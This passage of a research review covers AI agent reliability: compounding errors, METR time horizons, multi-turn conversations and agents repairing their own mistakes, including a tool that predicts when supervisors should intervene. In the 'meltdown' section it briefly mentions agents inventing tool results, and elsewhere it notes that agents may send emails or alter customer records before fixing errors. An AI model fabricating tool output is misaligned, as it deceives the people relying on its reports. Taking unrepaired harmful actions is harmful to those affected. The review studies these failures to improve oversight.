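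Larger models kept going for more turns. Three with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, so size had largely solved the problem of length. Self-conditioning remained, as these models still became less accurate when the share of wrong answers in their history rose.

When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, earlier errors no longer lowered their accuracy, which stayed about the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. The setup also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, so they may have ignored the earlier errors rather than found and corrected them. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not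 stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy, so the benefit doesn't come simply from writing more.

Reasoning also let models do more within one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy or better, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

As one remedy, Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new addition. This helped Gemma3 early on, but the extra text filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and its accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck. Showing Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total, where the model needs only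 the latest figure, but many tasks depend on decisions made much earlier.

Keeping a running total is also simpler than most agents' work, which offers many possible actions and often more than one correct route. To look for self-conditioning in more realistic settings, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, looked like self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks in a text-based world. These figures are rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it does not know what else to do. Only the experiment with altered histories shows that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

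### Do agents have a half-life?

The constant-error model can also be compared with results on practical tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long a skilled person takes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to models and fitted a curve relating success to human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It describes task difficulty rather than the agent's running time, which is usually much shorter than a person's.

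*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a simple model fitted these results about as well as METR's curve. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

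The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for higher reliability. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord used METR's figures of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's later figures for the same model as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The predicted ratio lies between these two, so the comparison is too noisy to test the model well.

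Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any one failure makes the whole task fail, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which under a constant failure rate implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20% of tasks that long. This could be because people are better at correcting errors, or because the results combined workers of varying ability.

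Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026. His paper *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a new analysis that fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for whether the failure rate rises or falls. A value of 1 means the rate is constant, and a lower value means it falls. The values for agents clustered around 0.6, and the value for people was 0.37. On this reading, an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later minute.

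Ord had already described a problem with that conclusion in a footnote to his first paper. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate never changes within any task. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half. It completes 63% of 10-step tasks, 47% of 20-step tasks and 39% of 30-step tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, chosen to match the 63%, the agent would complete only 39% of 20-step tasks and 25% of 30-step tasks. The agent seems to become more reliable as it goes only because most of its successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

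METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs of a task would have agreed only about 3% of the time. So some of the failures must come from tasks or steps that the model reliably can't do, rather than from random slips adding up.

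Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot show that failure rates fall within tasks, however precisely METR measures them. He instead compares repeated runs of the same task and finds no clear evidence that the failure rate falls for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results point to a rising failure rate, given several assumptions that the data can't confirm. In the newer data, the evidence disappears when he uses only tasks with measured human times.

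Even a rising rate would not necessarily mean that errors accumulate, because longer tasks may be harder for agents minute by minute. The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths and insert errors deliberately. Sinha and colleagues did something similar, using sums rather than software.

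### Where METR's measurements stand

The models have improved so much that METR has had trouble finding tasks long enough to test them. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

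On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did less well where success was harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that models designed some evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

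The growth in AI time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier method with more uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

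Longer horizons may reflect better recovery as well as fewer errors. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons to several improvements, including greater reliability and an "ability to adapt to mistakes". METR scores the finished task, so an agent that repairs an error gets the same credit as one that never made it. In the formula, the horizon depends only on the product (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so different combinations of error rate and repair rate can give the same horizon.

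A working week is more than forty times the length of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. If the constant-rate model were right and the task suites were comparable, lasting errors would have become about forty times rarer. Models could have achieved this by making a fortieth as many errors, or by making a quarter as many and repairing 90% of them. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs nine errors in ten has the same success rate as one that errs on 0.1% and repairs none, but it makes ten times as many errors. Some of those errors may lead it to send an email or change a customer's record before it repairs them. To tell how much of the improvement came from fewer errors and how much from more repairs, researchers would have to count both within each run.

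### Runs that spiral out of control

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. In the standard harness, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more.

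The time people took on a task was again a poor guide to the number of steps it needed. Document tasks that took people 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of similar length. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished work, software scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

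Khanal and colleagues argue that success fell faster than it would if errors were independent, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. Their evidence is thin. They treat tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as about four times as long as the shortest ones, and Qwen3 30B's success rate of 22.2% is below the 33.0% expected if errors were independent. But eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. Khanal and colleagues also point out that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 25% of runs on the longest tasks, up from 1% on the shortest. Failures that early suggest the longer tasks were harder from the start.

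Their most surprising result concerns "meltdown", their term for when an agent stops making coherent progress and begins to loop, contradict itself or invent tool results. They detect it by measuring how varied the agent's tool use was over the last five steps. Their measure is entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of calls that go to tool *i*. It ranges from 0 bits, when the agent uses one tool throughout, to 2.32 bits, when it uses five different tools. They count a meltdown as starting at the first step where entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps before.

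On the longest tasks, the measure flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, typically starting around steps 17 and 24, respectively. These two models also had the highest partial-credit scores on those tasks, 0.87 and 0.89. Other strong models had much lower rates (4% for Kimi K2.5 and 0% for GLM-4.5 Air), and none of the six weaker models' runs were flagged. Khanal and colleagues think the two leaders attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control, while weaker models follow simple routines that fail quietly.

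An agent can meet this definition of meltdown while working normally. Three tools can produce at most 1.585 bits of entropy, so a flag requires at least four different tools in a short window. An agent may use four tools because it is lost, or because it is reading a file, searching the web, running a program and writing up the result. An agent that calls one tool repeatedly has an entropy of zero and is not flagged, even though meltdown is supposed to include looping. The numbers show that two strong models switched tools more erratically on long tasks, but they are weaker evidence that those models lose control more often than others.

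Khanal and colleagues propose that when entropy spikes, the harness should save the last verified state and restart the model with a fresh history. They had not tested this, but it resembles the shortened history that helped Gemma3 keep its running total. An agent in the middle of a software project would still need some record of its earlier work. But when the second harness let models keep notes and added them to every later prompt, none of the ten models scored higher on tasks longer than half an hour, and six scored lower. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the steps and space the notes used up. A mistaken note could also carry an error into all the steps that follow.

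## Conversations in which the instructions arrive piece by piece

When someone states a goal and adds details only after reading the reply, a model that answers the first message in full has to guess what is missing. If a later message contradicts the guess, the model has to notice the error and drop its earlier answer. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models do this, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first version of the paper came out in May 2025, and the models date from then or earlier.

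### Splitting an instruction

The researchers took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and divided each into pieces that together contained the same information. One GSM8K problem asks how long Jay needs to make enough snowballs for a fight. Slightly reworded, its pieces are:

1. When will Jay be ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
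4. He needs 60.
5. Every 15 minutes, 2 of them melt.

The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving a net gain of 12. A model that responds after the fourth piece will probably answer three hours, and has to correct this when a later piece includes the melting.

On most tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces of the instruction and revealed at most one per turn, choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation and rewording it to fit. Its prompt described a lazy user who volunteers little. The tested model was not told that more details would follow. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces, and only the model's best answer counted. Models therefore had several attempts, but only one when the whole instruction came in a single message.

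The rewording could also lower scores, so as a control the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. Models scored 95.1% as well on these lists as on the original instructions, so splitting and rewording explain little of the drop. GPT-4.1's scores, out of 100, show the pattern on all six tasks.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
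|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower in relative terms when the pieces arrived one at a time, equivalent to a fall from 90 to 55. Every model lost at least a third of its score. The two reasoning models did no better than the rest: o3 lost 36% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 39%.

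### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model, which let them compare good runs with bad ones. If *S* is the set of scores from those runs, then

aptitude = 90th percentile of *S*

unreliability = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*

Aptitude is roughly the score a model gets in a lucky conversation, and unreliability is the gap between its scores in lucky and unlucky ones. Both are averaged over instructions. Suppose a model's average score on ten instructions falls from 90 to 60 when they arrive in pieces. If it now solves six instructions every time and the other four never, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is zero. If it instead solves nine of them in about two runs out of three and the tenth never, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

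Giving the instructions in pieces seemed to hurt the models' reliability more than their aptitude. Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. With complete instructions, the more able models were also more reliable, but with instructions in pieces, all the models were about equally unreliable.

The small loss of aptitude does not rule out a large drop in how often the models succeed, because four of the six tasks score each run as either 0 or 100. On those tasks, an instruction that a model solves in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does one that it solves in only two. The models could still solve most of these instructions some of the time, but someone having a single conversation could not count on it.

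### From an early guess to a wrong answer

In one conversation, the simulated user asked Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without mentioning what he had baked. The model invented four kinds, starting with a chocolate croissant, and estimated the calories in each. When the user mentioned 200 mini cinnamon rolls and then 300 mini blueberry muffins, the model added them to its list as types E and F. It eventually calculated the correct calories for the rolls (40,000) and the muffins (45,000), but gave 45,000 as its final answer instead of the total of 85,000.

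Models could avoid such guesses by asking for the missing details, but they seldom do, and neither do coding agents in real sessions. On four of the tasks, the models usually gave a full answer in the first turn. On the programming and mathematics tasks, they sometimes waited, and their scores were higher when they did. Scores averaged 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Some of this difference may be due to the instructions, since those that lead a model to answer early may also be harder.

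The answers show signs of leftover guesses. In three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, answers grew with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions. Even the correct programs were 27% longer. Models also drew unevenly on what the user had told them. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% each for documents from the second and third turns.

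Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested more directly whether earlier answers cause the failures. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", then had the model write a new final answer. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Placeholders as long as the original replies had nearly the same effect as short ones, so the gain did not come from shortening the history.

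Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, replacing at least one of the replies raised the score. That figure probably overstates the harm, because the researchers had selected poor results and gave each conversation about six new chances to improve. Still, the two experiments are consistent if some replies do serious damage while many others are harmless or useful. They also suggest that over-reliance on earlier answers is only part of the explanation. Without those answers, the models still had to combine details scattered over several messages, and often failed.

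### Recaps, repetition and restarts

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini what the user had asked for. In one, the user repeated all the earlier pieces of the instructions with each new one. In the other, the user restated everything in a final message and the model tried again. The scores are averages over four tasks.

| Model | Original instruction | One piece per turn | Earlier pieces repeated each turn | Final recap |
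|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

Repetition recovered 18% of the lost points for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. The recap recovered 52% and 44%, but it had advantages that a real product would lack. It came after the last piece, and software cannot detect when a person has finished adding details. It also included a warning that the model's earlier answers were wrong. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it got all the pieces as a list in a new conversation, so the old conversation still lowered its score even with the recap.

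Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, helped much less when instructions came in pieces than when they were complete. Moving it from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points on complete instructions. With instructions in pieces, unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 29.7, even when the simulated user's temperature was also set to 0. Models can still give different replies to the same input at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Telling GPT-4o in advance that details might be missing, and that it could ask for them, raised its average score by about one point.

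The researchers therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything so far, then paste the result into a new conversation. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* repeats this advice for newer models. The advice is sensible, but it leaves most of the recovery to the user, who has to notice that the answer is wrong, decide that the conversation is not worth saving and check the summary for guesses left over from the old conversation. The evidence is also indirect, because the high scores in new conversations came from lists that researchers had checked, whereas the user would rely on a summary by the model that had lost track of the conversation.

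Software could do some of this instead. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the drop comes from a breakdown in communication rather than a lack of ability. They put a "mediator" between the user and the model to rewrite vague messages as explicit instructions, and report that it reduced the drop considerably.

Other groups have changed the model. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running memory of the conversation. These models beat models trained on full histories, even when both had the full history at test time. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to learn from their own behaviour on complete instructions, and concludes that this can largely close the gap when the only problem is missing detail. Like Tsui's work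 on "Wait", these results suggest that models can often solve the task but tend not to use that ability in this setting.

### A user who never objects

Laban and colleagues conclude that when models take a wrong turn, they "get lost and do not recover". Their experiment supports this only for cases where the user does not prompt the model to correct itself. The researchers told the simulated user to reveal the instructions in pieces and answer briefly, but did not tell it to point out mistakes in the model's replies. It sometimes objected, for example by insisting on a different sorting order, but the researchers found this to be rare. In Schegloff's terms, the listener almost never started a repair. Otherwise, the model's only clue to a mistake was a new detail that did not fit its answer, such as the melting snowballs.

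Real users sometimes object, rephrase or give up, but the experiment provides little evidence about how well a model recovers after a user says "no, that's wrong". The final recap is the closest test of this, but it combined an objection with a full restatement, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The 39% is therefore hard to apply to everyday use. Laban and colleagues think it is probably an underestimate, because their simulated user always supplied every detail and never strayed from the subject. But it may be an overestimate, because they split the instructions into the smallest pieces they could, while in a study they cite, people who had to convey a complete instruction in a chat gave all of it 34% of the time. Larger pieces did not remove the problem, though. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, splitting each instruction in two raised GPT-4o's unreliability from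 19 to 49 points.

Whether scores drop also depends on the kind of task. When the researchers gave two models a German document to translate two sentences at a time, the scores did not fall. New sentences left the earlier translations valid, whereas a new condition in a database query can change the whole query. Spreading a task over several turns is therefore not enough to cause the drop if the model can handle each turn separately.

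### Newer models

Models have improved since the original experiment, but unevenly. In February 2026 The Decoder reported that Laban's team had rerun the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, some of them small or old, on 414 of the original tasks. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% when the instructions came in one message to 55.4% when they came in pieces. The study scored only the final answer rather than the best one, so its results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The table shows two of the newer models.

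| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, in pieces | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 88.0% |
| School mathematics | 95.1% | 76.7% | 95.1% | 65.0% |
| Database queries | 94.4% | 43.0% | 94.4% | 42.1% |
| Calls to software tools | 86.5% | 41.3% | 95.2% | 51.0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna has almost solved the problem for short Python functions. On the database tasks, five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43%, which is odd because their abilities are very different. Part of the drop may therefore come from the test rather than the models, for example from details that become ambiguous once they are separated.

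Chen and colleagues also had the user propose a change and then reject it. For example, someone buying four bags might suggest two, then decide to stay with four. The task stayed the same, but average accuracy fell by another 8.1 points, and the new errors often contained the rejected detail. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points when the proposal and its rejection were in the same message as the full task, so the problem does not depend on several turns. Even two clarifying messages that changed nothing lowered the average by 4.4 points.

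*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found smaller losses when a user only added details. With two additions, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99% to 96% on school mathematics and from 80% to 76% on database queries, but from 65% to 46% on difficult web research. These conversations had only three turns, which may explain why the drops in mathematics and database queries were much smaller than in the other studies.

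Switching to a related task was harder. After two switches, GPT 5.5 scored 87.5% in mathematics and 65% on database queries. Restating exactly what the user currently wanted at each turn raised the database score to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when given a single message. In software engineering, several agents' scores fell to zero when the user's wishes kept changing, but Tack and colleagues found that agents such as GPT 5.1 had used up their allowance of tool calls. Running out of calls is a different failure from losing track of the request, and a larger allowance might have avoided some of it.

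### Details that the model still has

A model that doesn't use an earlier detail may have lost it or may still have it. To find out which, Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight open models as they handled requests such as searches and bookings. They trained simple classifiers to read information from the models' internal activations at different points in a conversation.

The details were still there. The classifiers identified a value, such as a time or a name, with 96% to 99% accuracy at the place where the user had mentioned it. Just before the model acted, their accuracy was only 18% to 31%, although they identified which kinds of detail were relevant fairly well. When the researchers stopped the model from attending to the original mention, it chose the right value much less often, so it had been relying on that mention.

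This arrangement causes trouble when the user changes a value, because the old mention stays in the history alongside the new one. The classifiers could detect both. After the change, blocking the old value still affected the models' choices, but on average less than half as much as when that value was current. In the turn with the change, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, the new mention's advantage had disappeared in four models, and the other four depended more on the old mention.

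Dokme and Heck sorted cases in which a model left a requirement out of its search by what went wrong. Sometimes the model had no clear internal sign that the requirement was relevant, sometimes it favoured the wrong value, and sometimes it had both right but still omitted the requirement. In this last group, when the missing field's name was added without its value, Qwen-7B filled it in correctly 93% of the time and Llama-8B 49%. A prompt that identifies what is missing may therefore help more than a general reminder to reread the conversation.

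They built a small controller on this principle. It uses the model's activations to identify which fields the search should include, takes the values from the user's messages, and edits the search before it runs. Across five models, the share of searches that were exactly right rose from 31.8% to 62.1%. The controller repaired 40% of wrong searches and left 96.5% of right ones intact. Asking the model to write out everything the user currently wanted, then building the search from that summary, repaired 21% of wrong searches and left only 50% of right ones intact. This is a reason for caution about asking for a summary from a model that has lost track of the request, though these were small open models and the summary had to fit a strict format.

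The share of tasks completed rose from 27.2% to 37.1%, a smaller gain than in correct searches. When the researchers supplied searches built from the user's actual requirements, the models still completed 42.3% of tasks, so most of the remaining failures had other causes.

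## Errors that agents repair without help

When an agent clicks the wrong button, the next page often makes the mistake obvious, so the agent can repair some of its errors without help from a person or a monitoring program. A model reviewing its own answer has no such evidence, and in Laban's conversations the only clue was a new detail from the user. How often agents repair their own errors matters to their supervisors, because stepping in takes time and may interrupt a repair already under way.

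Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, counted the errors that agents repaired without help in existing records of their work. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 runs and 1,403 errors. In the desktop runs, taken from the OSWorld-Verified benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 operated browsers, spreadsheets and other programs through their graphical interfaces. In the web runs, taken from Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 used websites through a harness called SeeAct.

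### What counts as a repair

The researchers recorded up to three points for each error. Onset is the step where the error first appears. Recognition is the earliest step where the agent acknowledges the error or clearly tries to correct it. Recovery is the earliest step where the record shows that the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone. Undoing the action or finding another valid route counts as recovery, but an agent's statement that it has fixed the problem is not enough.

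In one web task, an agent looking for flights on Delta's site had to enter "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, as the departure point. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It noticed the error at step 5, two steps after making it, and repaired it at step 8 by reopening Delta's site. In ReInBench, recovery means repairing a single error, so this counts as a recovery even though the agent still had to find a flight.

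Agents repaired 725 of the errors, including 172 that they showed no sign of recognizing. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages after it has all the information it needs, then choose the product that meets the user's requirements. This ends the loop, but there is no sign in the record that the agent noticed it.

Two language models labelled the errors independently. Three researchers then checked every label and reread the whole run when the models disagreed. They could see the models' labels as they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree.

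### How often and how quickly agents recover

Agents repaired 54.8% of desktop errors and 32.8% of web errors. The last two columns of the table follow from the published counts.

| Model and setting | Runs | Errors | Share repaired | Errors per run | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.93 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 1.01 | 0.35 |
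| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The lower rate on the web does not show that web errors are harder to repair. The model and harness were different, and the web records had no screenshots, so the researchers may have been unable to confirm some repairs.

Sonnet 4.5 left a third as many unrepaired errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made fewer errors, which reduced the number by a factor of about 1.9, and it repaired a larger share of them, which reduced it by a further factor of 1.6. METR's time horizons combine these two kinds of improvement.

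Repair rates may differ partly because the models made errors on different tasks. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors, Sonnet 4.5 64.4% and Kimi K2.5 52.7%. The gap between the Claude models is still about 20 points, while Kimi's rate is eight points lower than across all its tasks. Even on the same task, the models made different errors, and some errors are easier to fix than others.

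Neither Claude model is current. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives retirement dates of February 19, 2026 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and November 30, 2026 for Sonnet 4.5. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, lists success rates of 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 62.9% for Sonnet 4.5, and 86.0% for the newer Claude Fable 5. ReInBench has no runs by Fable 5, so it can't show how much of that gain came from better repair.

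Most repairs were quick, with a median of two steps from onset to recovery on the desktop and three on the web. Agents typically recognised an error about one step after making it, but the time they then took to correct it varied more. The longest repairs took 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web.

These medians leave out the errors that agents never repaired, but someone who has just seen an agent make a mistake doesn't know whether it will be repaired. Half of all desktop errors had been repaired only after about 91% of the eventual repairs had happened, which took much longer than two steps. On the web, agents repaired fewer than half of all errors. Some of the unrepaired errors may have come too late in the run for the agent to fix them.

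### Repairs and finished tasks

Repairing only some of the errors seems to have done little to help agents complete tasks. Among 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. This roughly fits the earlier assumption about long tasks that a single unrepaired error can ruin the result. But about a fifth of the runs without any repairs still succeeded, so some of the errors must have been harmless to the result.

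The figures are a correlation, so the repairs may not have caused the successes. Easier tasks and better models make both repair and completion more likely. The groups also differ in their number of errors, because a run with one error can only count as fully repaired or unrepaired, while a partly repaired run must contain at least two. Finally, an error that blocks the task will usually remain unrepaired in a failed run, so part of the correlation follows from the definitions.

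Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from their repairs. After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. The same gap would appear without any learning if some types of error are easier to fix than others, since an error of a type that the agent had already repaired was likely to be fixable too. An agent that had learned more from the first error might also have avoided making the second.

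Coding agents show a similar association between repair and success. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) covers about 4,000 errors in 1,805 runs by eight models. Successful runs averaged 2.09 errors, and the agents recovered from 95.0% of them. Failed runs averaged 2.71 errors, with recovery from 73.5%. Successful runs therefore had about 0.1 unrepaired errors on average, compared with 0.7 in failed runs. Snorkel concludes that recovery matters more than avoiding errors, but its comparison has the same built-in association between repair and success as ReInBench's. A language model labelled the errors, and Snorkel offers developers datasets and test environments for improving recovery.

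In Snorkel's breakdown by type of error, agents recovered in 96% of cases where a file lacked permission to run, a problem with a clear error message and a standard fix. They recovered in only 16% of the 38 cases where the system could not find a network address, which an agent often cannot fix.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people check the labels on 1,794 coding runs by seven models. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded in time to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Successful repairs took a median of five steps and failed attempts took 12, so a long repair is a reason to doubt that the agent has found the real cause.

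### A smaller model and a stricter count

In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) found much less repair in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks that involve several rounds of tool use, including customer service for airlines and shops. GPT-5.6 Terra marked each wrong step and judged whether Qwen3-8B later corrected it. About 84% of runs contained an error. Qwen3-8B repaired 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it repaired every error in only 14.2% of the runs that had any.

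In one case, an agent converted a budget of 20,000 Chinese yuan to $2,857.14 but entered 20,000 as the limit in the dollar field. It noticed the mistake while reasoning about its previous action and entered the right figure.

The difference from ReInBench comes partly from how the researchers counted. Li and Cai told the judge to accept a repair only if the agent took remedial action and the record showed that it worked. ReInBench also counts errors as repaired if they disappeared during ordinary work. Without the 172 repairs that lacked visible recognition of the error, its overall rate would fall from 51.7% to 39.4%, still about twice Qwen3-8B's. Li and Cai also counted every wrong step, while ReInBench treats repeated failed attempts at a repair as part of one error, so an agent that keeps repeating a mistake scores worse under Li and Cai's method.

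Li and Cai then trained the model on runs in which hints from a stronger model had helped it recover from errors, removing the hints before each training update. Its average score rose from 39.6 to 45.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning had barely changed the share of wrong steps the model repaired, and with the new training that share was only 2.5 points higher. The trained model also made fewer errors, which probably contributed more to the higher score than the additional repairs did.

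### Whether to wait or intervene

If supervisors could tell which errors an agent would repair, they could step in only for the rest. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. It receives the task and up to five steps ending with the error, including the agent's reasoning and any screenshots. Classifiers trained on past errors estimate the chance of recovery, and a language model makes a yes-or-no prediction from the same steps. ReCoF uses that prediction to adjust how much weight each classifier gets.

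ReCoF identified 74.7% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would leave unrepaired, compared with 56.6% for the language model alone. The figures were 64.4% and 56.5% for Sonnet 4.5, and 58.9% and 44.4% for Kimi K2.5. About 70% of ReCoF's warnings were right. It also made better predictions overall than an adapted version of Wink, a system that sends corrections to coding agents.

The test sets were small. Judging by the published percentages, Sonnet 4.5's test set contained 63 errors, 23 of them unrepaired. On average, ReCoF caught about 15 of those 23 and raised about seven false alarms.

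A missed error goes unrepaired, so the agent wastes steps and may build further work on the mistake or take an action that nobody can undo. After a false alarm, a person or program interrupts an agent that would have recovered alone, which takes up attention and may disrupt the agent's work. Duan and colleagues tuned ReCoF to predict both recoveries and lasting errors well, but did not estimate how much harm each kind of wrong prediction would do. Someone supervising payments should accept more false alarms than someone supervising the first draft of a document.

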